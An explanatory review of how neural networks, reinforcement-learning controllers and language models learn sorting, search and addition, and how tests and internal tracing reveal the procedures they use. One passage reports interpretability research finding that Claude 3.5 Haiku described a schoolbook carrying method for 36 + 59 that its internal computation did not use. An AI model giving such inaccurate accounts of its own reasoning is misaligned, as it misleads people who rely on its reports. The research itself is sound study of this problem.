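The basic interface has three types of instruction: swap a pointer's item with its right-hand neighbour, move a pointer by one position, and copy one pointer's position to another. These are enough for bubble sort or insertion sort. In the list 3 1 2 1, with a pointer on the 3, a controller running bubble sort receives only the information that this item is larger than the next one. It swaps them, giving 1 3 2 1, and moves the pointer right.

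A swap can't lose or duplicate an item, so the output always contains the same items as the input. Separate software, not the controller, counts the neighbouring pairs that are in order and ends the run once they all are. The controller can therefore fail only by running out of steps, and a score of 100% means that every test list was sorted within the step limit.

For quicksort, the researchers added an instruction that swaps the items under any two pointers, and two functions that the controller can call. The software keeps track of the calls and restores the pointers after each one. The controller also receives the name of the current function and its own previous action, so it can distinguish situations that would otherwise look the same.

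Every step costs a fixed amount c, so a run of T steps earns −cT. Training changes the weights in the direction

(G − V) · ∇log p(a | s) + λ · ∇log p(a′ | s)

The term with G, the reward that follows action a in situation s, is a form of REINFORCE with a learned baseline V, as in the RL-NTM. In the other term, a′ is the action that a teacher program would take in the same situation. That term's weight λ is only 0.001, so the controller can choose a different action from the teacher's when doing so saves steps.

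Li and colleagues also trained controllers without the teacher's term. These controllers needed an extra reward for each swap that increased the number of neighbouring pairs in order.

### How much of the list to show

Before rewarding fewer steps, the researchers tested how the way the list was presented to the controller affected generalization. They trained two networks to imitate teacher programs on lists of 10 to 20 items. One received the comparisons between all pairs of items and could swap any two. It sorted every test list of 10 or 20 items, but only 72% of lists of five items, 33% of lists of 30, and no lists of 40 or more. The other used the four pointers and sorted every list at every tested length up to 1,000 items.

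This is strong evidence for the pointer design as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the view, because the two networks also differed in architecture, instructions and teachers.

In *Neural Logic Machines* (2019), Dong, Mao and colleagues trained a network to sort lists by swapping two items at a time. At each step, the network received the comparisons between all pairs of items and chose which two to swap. It got a reward of 1 for sorting the list and a penalty of 0.01 for each swap. After training on lists of 4 to 10 items, it sorted every test list of 50 items.

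The way the two networks combine comparisons might explain the difference. In the full-view network of Li and colleagues, each item receives an average of the information from all the others. If exactly one item to its right is smaller, that item contributes 1/14 of the average in a list of 15 but only 1/39 in a list of 40. Dong and colleagues use the maximum and minimum instead, so a single smaller item has the same effect at any list length. No experiment has separated this from the other differences between the systems.

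Dong and colleagues report that their learned sorts could be interpreted as selection sort, bubble sort or other methods, depending on the random seed and training settings. The network in their published results sorted 50 items in about 45 swaps, which is practically the minimum. For random lists without repeats, the minimum averages 50 − (1 + ½ + … + 1/50), or about 45.5. Selection sort reaches this minimum because each swap puts an item in its final place.

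Bubble sort would need about 612 swaps for the same lists. Even for ten items, it averages 22.5 swaps, more than the 20 allowed in training. The bubble-like controllers therefore probably resembled the textbook algorithm only loosely, because otherwise they could not have finished most of the longest training lists.

### What the step counts reveal

Step counts are especially informative for the quicksort interface because it allows both fast and slow procedures. Li and colleagues trained the controllers for this interface on lists of 30 to 50 items because simple methods are often faster on shorter lists. Every controller in the table sorted every test list.

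| Procedure | Average steps, 100 items | Average steps, 1,000 items | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort, the teacher | 1,840.2 | 27,633.5 | 15.0 times |
| Reward with imitation | 1,717.4 | 25,635.0 | 14.9 times |
| Reward alone | 5,166.5 | 502,035.5 | 97.2 times |
| Insertion sort, on the basic interface | 5,077.5 | 501,051.7 | 98.7 times |

Going from 100 to 1,000 items multiplies the number of steps by 10 × (log 1,000 / log 100) = 15 if steps grow as n log n, and by 100 if they grow as n². The increase is almost exactly 15-fold for quicksort and the controller that partly imitated it. It is close to 100-fold for the controller trained on reward alone, which learned a quadratic procedure even though its interface was built for divide-and-conquer sorting.

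The controller's step counts are also within 2% of insertion sort's at both lengths. A random list of n different items has n(n−1)/4 pairs in the wrong order on average, or 249,750 for 1,000 items. Swapping two neighbours can correct only one such pair, and insertion sort takes about two steps for each, a swap and a move, so it needs about 499,500 steps plus a little bookkeeping. The controller probably also worked mainly by swapping neighbours, but step counts alone can't prove this because different procedures can take the same number of steps.

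On the basic interface, the controller trained on reward alone behaved more like bubble sort. It averaged 748,784.5 steps for 1,000 items, against 750,519.3 for the hand-written version. Bubble sort makes about n(n−1)/2 moves and n(n−1)/4 swaps, or 749,250 steps for 1,000 items. The controller again sorted every test list.

The extra reward for putting neighbours in order may have encouraged these slow methods. Without discounting, this reward has the same total for every run that sorts a given list, because the total depends only on the order at the start and at the end. But training gave less weight to later rewards. At one of the discount factors the researchers tried, 0.99 per step, a reward 200 steps away counts for 13% of its value. Swapping two neighbours can earn this reward immediately, while quicksort's early swaps may put few neighbours in order. Li and colleagues found that the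 extra reward sped up learning but made it easier to get stuck with an inefficient procedure, and they did not use it to train any of the controllers that beat quicksort.

The list lengths used in training also made the slow method fairly competitive with quicksort. On 20 items, the controller trained on reward alone needed 220.6 steps, fewer than quicksort's 241.8. It needed about 24% more steps than quicksort on 30 items and about 67% more on 50. It would have had to learn function calls and partitioning to save a few hundred steps per list.

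The controllers trained with imitation improved on their teachers. On the basic interface, the one that learned from insertion sort saved 9.1 steps on 10 items, 96.3 on 100 and 994.7 on 1,000, or about one step per item. The teacher uses two steps per item to copy a pointer and move it to the next item, so the controller may have learned to skip one of these steps. On a list of 1,000, the saving is only 0.2% of the total steps.

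The improvement on quicksort was larger, at 7% for 1,000 items and 8% for 100,000. The saving per item also grew, from 1.2 steps at 100 items to 3.8 at 100,000. The saving therefore probably comes from the passes that split the list, since each item goes through more of them in a longer list. Li and colleagues provide videos of the learned procedures but don't write them out as algorithms.

Each step requires running a neural network, so fewer steps do not mean less computing time. Testing the quicksort-trained controller on 100 lists of 100,000 items took three days, or about 43 minutes per list. An ordinary quicksort program takes a small fraction of a second. The researchers acknowledge that the method is slow and hope that future processors will include hardware for such networks.

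### A search procedure that slows down

In another task, the controller had to find a given value in a sorted list or report that it was missing. Linear search checks the items one after another. Binary search looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats, so doubling the list's length adds only about one round. The controller could use either method because it had an instruction that moved a pointer to the midpoint between two others. Each step carried a fixed penalty, and a wrong answer carried a large one.

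With binary search as its teacher, the controller answered every test question correctly. On 50 items it averaged 7.0 steps, fewer than binary search's 9.2. On 500 items it needed 41.5 steps compared with binary search's 19.1, and on 1,000 it needed 85.8 compared with 21.8. The controller's step count grew close to logarithmically near the training lengths but linearly far beyond them.

A controller that halved the range a few times and then checked the remaining items one by one would produce similar numbers. Li and colleagues call the result a sign of "some level of specialization" but do not say which procedure the controller used. Accuracy tests alone would not have revealed the change, because the answers stayed correct.

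### Learned sorts that people can read

*Automatic Algorithm Development Using New Reinforcement Programming Techniques* (White, Martinez and Rudolph, 2012) describes an earlier system that produced a sort that can be followed by hand. The system used Q-learning with a table of values instead of a neural network. It could move or reset variables such as i and j, swap the items at positions i and j, and stop. It earned 100 points for stopping with a sorted list and was penalized for stopping too early. A swap earned 10 points if it put an out-of-order pair in order and lost 10 otherwise. There was no penalty per step, but discounting later rewards favoured short runs.

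Training on the single list 4 3 2 1 was enough in 90% to 95% of runs. The researchers tested each learned procedure on all 24 orderings of four items and resumed training if it failed on any of them. They cut the most common procedure from 226 situations to 17 and translated it into ordinary code.

The program sweeps two positions, i and j, through the list. When their items are out of order, it swaps them and moves only j, which widens the gap between the positions. Otherwise i follows j. If the program swapped any items during a sweep, it starts again from the beginning. White and colleagues call the algorithm novel. In their tests, it used fewer comparisons on average than bubble sort and selection sort, and fewer than insertion sort on lists longer than about 150 to 175 items.

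The paper gives an informal proof that the program sorts every list, and its main idea is sound. The program stops only after a sweep without swaps. In such a sweep, i is right behind j whenever the program compares two items, so it has checked every neighbouring pair and the list must be in order. Every swap reduces the number of out-of-order pairs, so only finitely many sweeps can contain swaps.

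However, the proof misses the case of a list with one item, on which the program loops forever. In that case, j reaches the end while i is still at the start. On longer lists this happens only after swaps, so the program responds by resetting j and beginning another sweep. The printed code also sets j to 0 in a place where the table of learned actions increases it, so it would never get past the start of any list. Both mistakes are easy to find and fix because the procedure is written out, which would be much harder with a network's weights.

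### AlphaDev's assembly programs

AlphaDev also produces programs that people can read, but in assembly code, the individual instructions that a processor carries out. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues published the results in Nature in 2023 as *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. Three of the 2020 study's four researchers, Li, Kohli and Vinyals, also worked on AlphaDev. A neural network guides a search that adds one instruction at a time. The reward depends on whether the program sorts its test inputs and on its length or measured running time. The finished program runs without the network.

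AlphaDev worked on very short lists, which larger sorting programs sort many times. For exactly three items, it found a program with 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the human benchmark. For four items it matched the benchmark at 28, and for five its program had 42 instructions instead of 46. The researchers translated the programs into C++, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted them. The new code was up to 70% faster on sequences of five items and about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000.

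One of its savings depends on an earlier step in the program. Part of the standard program for three items calculates the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier comparison has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so this part needs to find only the smaller of A and B, which saves an instruction. Without that comparison, the shortened part would turn 2 3 1 into 2 3 2, losing the 1. Unlike swapping values, copying them between storage locations can lose items, so the complete program has to be tested.

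Complete testing is practical here because a program that only compares and copies values behaves the same way on all lists with the same relative order. Counting ties, three items have 13 possible orders and five have 541. A program that sorts one list of each order correctly is correct for every list of that length, with no assumptions about longer lists.

AlphaDev also used an unusual structure in its program for sorting up to four items. The human-written version checks the length and calls a separate routine for two, three or four items. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three items whenever there are at least three, then uses a simplified routine to place the fourth if there is one.

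Later criticism mainly concerns what AlphaDev's results show about reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that the system had "uncovered a faster algorithm for sorting". Justine (2023), a programmer who examined the code, found that one published piece was only a building block for the three-item sort and complained that the paper and announcement had not said so. The paper explains that the shortcut needs an earlier comparison. However, the announcement's wording could easily suggest a new general method, although the gains came from routines for sorting a handful of items.

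Other search methods can also find such programs. Mankowitz and colleagues report that a search based on random changes matched AlphaDev's fixed-length sorts with less computation when it started from a nearly optimal program. It did worse when it started from nothing, and on programs for varying lengths. Ullrich and Hack later used a systematic search to produce sorting programs for three to five items, and they report that one for four items outperforms the previous best. AlphaDev's programs are still correct and useful, but these results weaken the case that reinforcement learning was needed to find them.

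Mankowitz and colleagues proved that 17 instructions is the minimum for sorting three items, but only with the instructions they allowed. Their proof used an exhaustive search covering roughly 10³² programs. On a web page titled *Faster sorting beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev*, a company claims a nine-instruction program that uses instructions operating on several values at once, and a 14-instruction program without them for numbers that cannot be negative. These are the company's own results. They don't contradict the proof, because a different set of instructions can have a different minimum.

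### Whether departing from the teacher matters

Li and colleagues aim to depart from the teacher, since supervised learning "can at best match a teacher". Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers run the C++ sorts trillions of times a day, so even a small saving can matter. On this view, a learned procedure that differs from quicksort is a success if it sorts correctly in fewer steps.

The objection is that people trust quicksort because of proofs about it, and those proofs do not carry over to a changed procedure. Cai and colleagues could prove their recursive network correct because it matched a correct program in every possible situation. Li and colleagues say the same strategy could work for their controllers trained purely by imitation, and they estimate that the basic interface has about 35 billion possible inputs to check. They concede that the strategy cannot work for controllers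 trained by reward, because these no longer match the teacher, and they leave that problem open.

What each system has lost or kept depends on the guarantee:

| Learned sort | Evidence that it sorts correctly | Evidence about its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reward with imitation of quicksort | tested up to 100,000 items | average steps measured, no proven limit |
| Li and colleagues, reward alone | tested up to 1,000 items | average steps measured, quadratic growth |
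| Dong and colleagues | tested on lists of 10 and 50 items | average swaps measured |
| White and colleagues | informal proof, which fails for one item | average comparisons measured |
| AlphaDev, fixed lengths | can be tested on every possible order | shortest length proved for three items, speed measured |

The pointer-based controllers were tested on impressively long lists, but on relatively few of them. If a controller correctly sorts 100 random lists of a given length, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Training also used only shuffled lists of different numbers, and Li and colleagues report no separate test with repeated values. If two pointers were on different items with equal values, the controller would receive a combination of comparison results that never occurred in training.

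They also report no test on nearly sorted lists, which are common in practice and very hard for their teacher. The teacher always splits the list around the last item. If a list of 1,000 items is in order except for the first two, which are swapped, the last item is almost always the largest, so nearly every split removes only one item. The teacher would need about a million steps instead of 27,600. Departing from this version of quicksort therefore gives up a proof of correctness, but it doesn't give up a guarantee of speed on such lists, because the teacher has none. The learned controller might do better or worse than the teacher on them.

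The missing proof also matters less when a system checks the result. The software around the controller confirms that the list is in order before it ends the run, and if the controller reaches its step limit, a user could switch to an ordinary sorting program. The output would then be correct however the controller worked, though a failed attempt would waste time. This is possible because checking a sorted list takes only one pass, whereas confirming that a value is missing in the search task can require another search.

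A proof may not require a teacher. On the basic interface, a program could check every possible input to confirm that the controller never swaps neighbours that are already in order. Every swap would then correct one out-of-order pair, so the controller could make at most n(n−1)/2 swaps on a list of n items. One would still have to prove that the controller cannot move its pointers forever without making a swap, the kind of endless loop that White and colleagues' proof missed.

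## Language models that sort and calculate with written steps

A language model can sort 3 1 2 1 by writing 3, then 1 3, then 1 2 3, and finally 1 1 2 3. This is insertion sort. To write each list, the model needs only the previous list and the next input item. The text serves the purpose that Zaremba and Sutskever intended for the RL-NTM's memory tape.

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers can use all the earlier tokens to compute the next one. The vectors computed for earlier tokens stay available, but the model could recompute them from the text. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore describes written steps as the state of a process, which the text carries between computations that keep no state of their own.

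The information stored in the written steps seems to matter more than their readability. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), deleting everything except numbers and symbols from the steps had little effect. Replacing whole numbers with special tokens that people can't read improved results on five-digit multiplication but worsened them on another type of problem, where the tokens had to store larger numbers.

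A language model's written steps are only partly like a tape. The model can't erase what it has written, and it can compute far more between two tokens than a controller with 35 LSTM cells can between two moves. It might sort a short list internally and write the answer at once. If it does write steps, the answer may depend on them, or they may only imitate worked solutions from the training data. Readers can easily mistake steps written in English for an explanation of how the model reached its answer, a mistake they wouldn't make with the vectors on the RL-NTM's tape.

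### Sorting numbers the model cannot see

In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid the numbers from their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and showed it only labels such as A, B, C and D, so it could not sort internally. The model could choose two labels to compare, and outside software then added the result, such as A > B, to the text. It could also swap the positions of two items. These actions were extra outputs alongside the model's vocabulary, whereas language models usually write commands as text for other software to find and run.

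Training began with 20,000 simpler problems, mostly about ordering items, and continued with 80,000 problems that required sorting two to five items. The reward depended on whether the hidden numbers ended up in order, and it penalized excessive comparisons and swaps. When every attempt at a problem failed, the system replayed the attempts, forced the model to use one of the new actions at a plausible point, and reinforced the result according to how much the reward improved.

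The model sorted every four-item test list correctly after about 70 training steps, each covering 256 problems. Yue and colleagues contrast this with AlphaDev's million steps, but the comparison favors their model, which had already learned a lot from text and didn't have to build a program from machine instructions. It still made errors on five-item lists, even though the sorting problems included more of these than four-item lists. Its overall accuracy was more than 10% higher than that of the best version that used text commands.

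If the model always takes its most probable action, the comparison results determine everything it does. The researchers could therefore draw its complete decision tree for four items. They removed comparisons that made no difference to the outcome and summarized the rest as a program, which in slightly different words runs:

```
compare A with B, A with C, and A with D
for each of the pairs B and C, B and D, C and D:
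    if A lies between the two, skip this pair
    otherwise compare them
sort the items with as few swaps as possible
```

On the list 3 1 4 2, A is 3, B is 1, C is 4 and D is 2. The first three comparisons show that A is larger than B and D but smaller than C. Since A lies between B and C, and between D and C, the program skips those two pairs and compares only B with D. These four comparisons determine the order B, D, A, C. Three swaps complete the sort, giving 1 3 4 2, then 1 2 4 3, then 1 2 3 4. The method resembles quicksort, with A as the item that splits the list.

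The program still makes an unnecessary comparison on some lists. On 1 3 2 4, A is the smallest item, so the program has to compare the other three. Its comparisons show that B is larger than C and smaller than D, so C must be smaller than D, but the program compares C with D anyway.

The program as printed averages five comparisons. It makes six when A is the smallest or largest item, which happens in half of all lists, and four otherwise. Yue and colleagues report an average of 4.833, which is correct if the program also skips the last comparison whenever B lies between C and D.

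| Procedure for four items | Average comparisons | Average swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 5.708 | 1.917 |
| Trained model, redundant comparisons removed by hand | 4.833 | 1.917 |
| Best version with text commands | 6.101 | 2.076 |
| Insertion sort | 4.917 | 3.000 |
| Built-in sort of GCC, a widely used compiler | 5.000 | 2.333 |
| Optimum | 4.667 | 1.917 |

The researchers say that both versions of their procedure outperform insertion sort, but the model itself made 16% more comparisons, and only the hand-edited version made fewer. Comparing all six pairs every time would have taken only slightly more comparisons than the model made. The model did better on swaps, using the minimum number. Merge sort, a textbook method that here sorts two pairs and then merges them, already achieves the optimal 4.667 comparisons.

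Four items form only six pairs, but the version with text commands averaged more than six comparisons, so it must sometimes have compared the same pair twice. It did this even though the earlier result was in its text.

The model can learn the order of the numbers only by making comparisons, so the written record shows exactly what information it had about them at each step. But the record doesn't show how the model inferred that B must be smaller than C, or how it chose the swaps. The last line of the program describes only the result of that internal computation. The program covers only four items, and Yue and colleagues tested nothing longer than five.

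### Two procedures inside a small sorting transformer

Researchers have examined the internal computation of much smaller transformers trained only to sort. These networks write no intermediate steps, but their output still serves as a memory. To continue a sorted list, a network can search the input for the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote. This is repeated scanning, except that attention covers the whole input at once instead of moving a read head along it. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) analyses a network with a single attention layer and cites an earlier finding that each number in such networks attends mainly to the next larger one.

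A second attention layer makes two different procedures possible. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on lists of 16 different numbers. All the networks they compared sorted lists of that length perfectly. When they removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted every list, while others sorted almost none. The networks that needed both layers also sorted longer lists almost perfectly, while those that needed only the first layer failed on them.

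The likely reason is that numbers in a longer list are closer together. For K different numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

(N + 1) / (K + 1)

With N = 256, this is about 15 for a list of 16 and about 2 for a list of 128. A list of 256 has to contain every number, so all its gaps are 1.

In the networks that relied on one layer, attention spread over several numbers near the correct one, and later parts of the network had to select among them. An average of 3.6 numbers received substantial attention at the training length, and 8.7 did on lists eight times longer. In the networks that used both layers, the first layer's average on the longer lists was 3.1.

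The networks that used both layers seem to divide the work. The first layer handles most small gaps. For medium gaps, it appears to give the second layer an upper limit, so the second layer searches only between the last number written and that limit. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing the first layer to attend to a chosen number. The second layer's attention usually moved to a number between the current one and the chosen one. This effect disappeared when the chosen number was very far away.

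Even short lists can expose the difference. The one-layer solution fails on lists of 16 consecutive numbers in random order, such as 41 to 56. Random training lists almost never look like this, so both kinds of network would score perfectly on new random lists of 16.

The starting weights largely determined which procedure a network learned. In one experiment, 26 of 100 networks used both layers when the two layers started with random weights of the same typical size, 0.01. Raising the typical size to 0.013 in the second layer increased the share to 100%, and raising it to 0.012 in the first layer reduced the share to zero. The task and the reward for a correct answer were the same in every case.

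Using more layers doesn't always mean a network has learned a better procedure. When the task was to find only the smallest number, the networks that relied on one layer did better on longer lists. The sorting failure also disappeared when each layer had two attention heads, which can select different information at the same time. These networks all handled longer lists using only the first layer.

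The training lists for sorting had no repeated values. Gatmiry and colleagues note that one attention layer can't sort repeated values unless it also receives information about positions.

Another approach is to train small transformers by reinforcement learning to sort a list step by step. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025) searches such networks for a representation of bubble sort. It notes that slow but valid strategies can earn the full reward, as they did for some of Li and colleagues' controllers.

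### Correct answers after invalid steps

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to write out a search by A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, before giving a path through a maze of 30 by 30 cells. Exact rules determine whether each written step of this search is correct, which is not the case for most text.

A* keeps a list of cells it could explore and always picks the one with the lowest value of

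f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The trace records each cell that joins the list and each cell that A* explores. Reed and de Freitas also trained on execution traces, but their network's calls changed a real array. Here the model only writes about a search, and nothing carries it out.

The model was a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B with about 380 million parameters, trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. A separate program replayed each trace and marked it invalid if, for example, it entered a wall or explored a cell that had never been added to the list.

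The model found a correct path in 79.9% of mazes without loops, the kind used in its training, and 97.7% of those correct answers came with a valid trace. A second model, trained on cave-like mazes with loops, found a correct path in 56.2% of such mazes, and 81.1% of its correct answers came with a valid trace. In about 8% of the first model's responses, the trace followed the rules of A* but led to a different path from the one the model gave.

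Valmeekam and colleagues overstate their results when they describe a "pronounced lack of correlation" between valid traces and correct answers. Their figures imply that, across all five kinds of test maze, only about 3% of the first model's responses with an invalid or mismatched trace had a correct path, compared with about 10% for the second model. A faulty trace was therefore a strong sign of a wrong answer. The results do refute the stricter claim that a correct answer requires a correct trace.

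The link weakened on harder problems. The researchers trained another model on 50,000 mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. Within that range, it solved 67.8% of new mazes, and 87.9% of the correct answers followed valid traces. It solved only 16.2% of mazes whose traces were 4,000 to 4,500 tokens long, and barely half of those correct answers followed valid traces. The model hadn't learned a search that worked reliably beyond the training lengths.

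In a more surprising experiment, the researchers paired each training maze with the trace from a different maze, followed by the correct path through the original maze. They also repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on general text. They trained it on 50,000 mazes, with the traces written as English sentences.

| Model and training mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, cave-like mazes made by a random walk |
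|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million parameters, no loops | none | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 380 million parameters, no loops | correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| 380 million parameters, no loops | swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| 380 million parameters, cave-like | correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| 380 million parameters, cave-like | swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, no loops | none | 99.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, no loops | correct | 100.0% | 53.4% |
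| Qwen3-8B, no loops | swapped | 98.0% | 38.1% |

For the small models, irrelevant traces worked about as well as correct ones and sometimes much better. A second training run on cave-like mazes, with different starting weights, gave the same ranking. A trace about another maze can't store partial results for the current one in any readable way, so the model must have found the path another way. Writing the trace may still have helped by giving the model more computation before it answered, but the experiment doesn't test this.

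With a smaller training set, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped some of the traces and recovered when they swapped all of them. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. This makes sense if a model can learn either to use the traces or to ignore them, but struggles when it can't tell which ones are useful.

The results for Qwen3-8B are different. Training on correct traces worked better than training on swapped ones for all five kinds of maze, and training on swapped traces mostly worked no better than training on answers alone. On one kind of maze with long corridors, the model solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 76.6% after swapped traces and 78.2% with no traces. The researchers call the results largely consistent with those for the small models, but the content of the traces clearly seems to matter for Qwen3-8B. They suggest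 that the model may already have seen maze problems, which could explain why it did so well without traces.

The swapped traces also can't show whether a model trained on correct traces uses them, because a model may rely on a useful memory when it has one, even if it would otherwise learn to work without it. The same group argues in *Position* (2025) against treating such tokens as a record of thinking. The maze results support that caution, but they don't show that written steps are generally irrelevant to the answer.

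Further training with a reward for correct paths improved the answers but did not reliably improve the traces. The small model trained on cave-like mazes went from solving 56.2% of such mazes to solving 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. That share stayed about the same in the small model trained on mazes without loops. The reward depended only on the answer, as it did for the RL-NTM.

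Trace length was also a poor guide to how much work a problem required. The model trained on mazes without loops solved only 5 of 100 problems on a grid with no maze. These problems are trivial for A* but looked nothing like the training mazes, and the model often generated text until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

A model can also give a correct answer and then describe a method it didn't use. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates parts of the original using 30 million components called features, which often respond to a recognizable property, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced how the features influenced one another and the answer.

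For 36 + 59, they found two main pathways working in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, and its features acted like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network also computed in parallel.

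When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, saying that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the carrying procedure. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that produced the two pathways.

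A test on another task supports part of this account. The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The last digit matches that of 9 + 9 = 18, which is good evidence that the features affect the answer.

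In a short calculation, the same model could also keep an intermediate result in its internal activations without writing it down. Given (4 + 5) * 3, it answered 27. The tracing showed that the features for 4 + 5, which normally push the model to output 9, also fed into the multiplication.

The model explained the carrying after it gave the answer, so the explanation could not have served as memory for the calculation. If the model had written the sum of the last digits and the carry first, later tokens could have depended on them. The example is therefore strong evidence against trusting this model's account of how it added two numbers, but weaker evidence about steps written before an answer. It also concerns one small model from 2024. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

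Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies circuit tracing to a mechanism that researchers already understood, so it can test the method but not the finding about addition. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes MIT work in which language models represent numbers as points on helices and add them by rotation. The two accounts of addition may be compatible. If one turn of a helix covered ten numbers, the position around the turn would give a number's last digit, and the position along the helix would give its approximate size.

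## Which tests reveal the procedure a network uses

The answer 95 was compatible with the carrying method that Claude 3.5 Haiku described, and researchers could find the two pathways behind it only by examining the model's internal features. Such detailed tracing may not be necessary for a sorting network, because different procedures fail on different lists and depend on different parts of the memory. A well-chosen test can therefore rule out some procedures, though no single test can rule out all but one.

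### Three sorters and seven tests

Suppose three networks, each with a tape, train on random lists of up to five whole numbers between 1 and 100, and 73 never comes up in training.

The insertion sorter keeps its growing sorted list on the tape. The address sorter uses 50 rows of its tape, one for the values 1 and 2, one for 3 and 4, and so on. It writes each item to its row, replacing whatever is there, and then reads the rows in order. The counting sorter leaves its tape blank and keeps one counter per value in its controller memory.

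Just before the network starts to write its answer, one test blanks the tape and another replaces the controller's state with its state from a run on another list.

| Sorter | 20 random items | Five items from 41 to 50 | A list with a 73 | Two equal items | Tape blanked | Controller state replaced | Steps for n items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort on a tape | right | right | right | right, original order kept | items lost | no change | order n², fewer if nearly in order |
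| Priority-to-address writing | right in 1% of lists | right in 4% of lists | no worse than usual | one item lost | items lost | no change | n + 50 |
| Counting in controller memory | right unless counts drift | right | 73 left out | right, but labels lost | no change | writes the other list, sorted | 2n |

Five random items go to five different rows 81% of the time, so the address sorter gets about a fifth of five-item lists wrong even in training. The values from 41 to 50 share only five rows, so five random items from that range go to five different rows in only 4% of lists.

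The insertion and counting sorters both sort short random lists perfectly, so accuracy on those lists doesn't show which is which. Blanking the tape distinguishes them, because only the insertion sorter needs the tape. Testing on clustered values identifies the address sorter, so these two tests are enough to tell the three networks apart.

The unseen value is informative only if the network receives numbers as magnitudes. If 73 is a symbol with its own input weights, training has never adjusted those weights, and even the insertion sorter may misplace it. Step counts distinguish all three sorters, as they distinguished fast from slow methods in Li and colleagues' experiments, but only if the network controls how many steps it runs. A Neural Turing Machine that must output one item per step takes the same number of steps whatever its procedure.

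A fourth procedure, repeatedly scanning the input, could produce a pattern that fits none of the rows. A network that used it would sort all these lists correctly, and neither intervention would affect it much, because it could read the input again.

### Why random tests miss errors

The Neural GPU, an architecture from *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without an error. It applies the same local operations to the whole input n times for an input of length n. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained such networks to add numbers. The networks got more than 99% of the sums right on random numbers much longer than those in training, even though a sum counted as wrong if one digit in 100 was wrong.

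The same networks failed when a carry had to travel across many digits, as in 99999999 + 1. An incoming carry passes through a position only if the two digits there add up to 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 possible pairs. In random decimal numbers, a carry therefore passes through k positions with probability 10⁻ᵏ, compared with 2⁻ᵏ in binary.

Most of the decimal networks became unreliable once a carry exceeded six digits, and the binary ones typically failed beyond about 20 bits. Tests on random numbers will rarely include a carry that passes through seven decimal positions, because one occurs in only about one in 240,000 random additions of 100-digit numbers.

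Adding long carries to the training data didn't solve the problem. The networks then usually handled carries of length 20, the longest possible in the 20-digit training numbers, but not carries of length 30.

Price and colleagues also trained a decimal adder with 1,121 different random seeds and measured the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks. For another 5.5% it was at least 33 digits, and the highest was 112. The gap between the two groups suggests they may have learned different procedures, but random sums would rarely distinguish them.

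A multiplication network with an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit numbers failed much more often when the product was 10¹⁰⁰ or 10¹⁰⁰ − 1. The networks also had trouble with single digits that had many leading zeros. In one published example, the network correctly multiplied 2 by 2, but returned a long string of wrong digits when each 2 had 99 leading zeros. In another test, one network got 38 of the 100 possible single-digit products wrong when the digits had leading zeros.

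The chance of drawing a 100-digit string with 99 leading zeros is 10⁻⁹⁹, so random testing would almost certainly miss these errors. Networks with different seeds failed on different padded products, so averaging several networks could remove that fault, but all of them failed on long carries.

Passing random tests shows only that a network's error rate is probably low on inputs drawn in the same way. A million correct random sums would show little about whether a network can compute 999…9 + 1. Similarly, people often sort lists that are already in order, but a random list of 20 different numbers is in order only about once in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ draws. A tester has to construct such lists deliberately, and a guess about the network's procedure helps the tester choose which ones.

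### Reading a value and changing it

Graves and colleagues' straight-line fit and Zaremba's autocorrelation plots both came from observing a network as it ran. Observation can show that a network stores something without showing that the network uses it.

The same is true of a probe, a small separate model that researchers train to predict some value from a network's internal state. A probe might well be able to read the number of 1s from the insertion sorter's controller, because every item passes through the controller on its way to the tape and may leave a trace there. But the procedure never uses that count, so changing it would not affect the answer.

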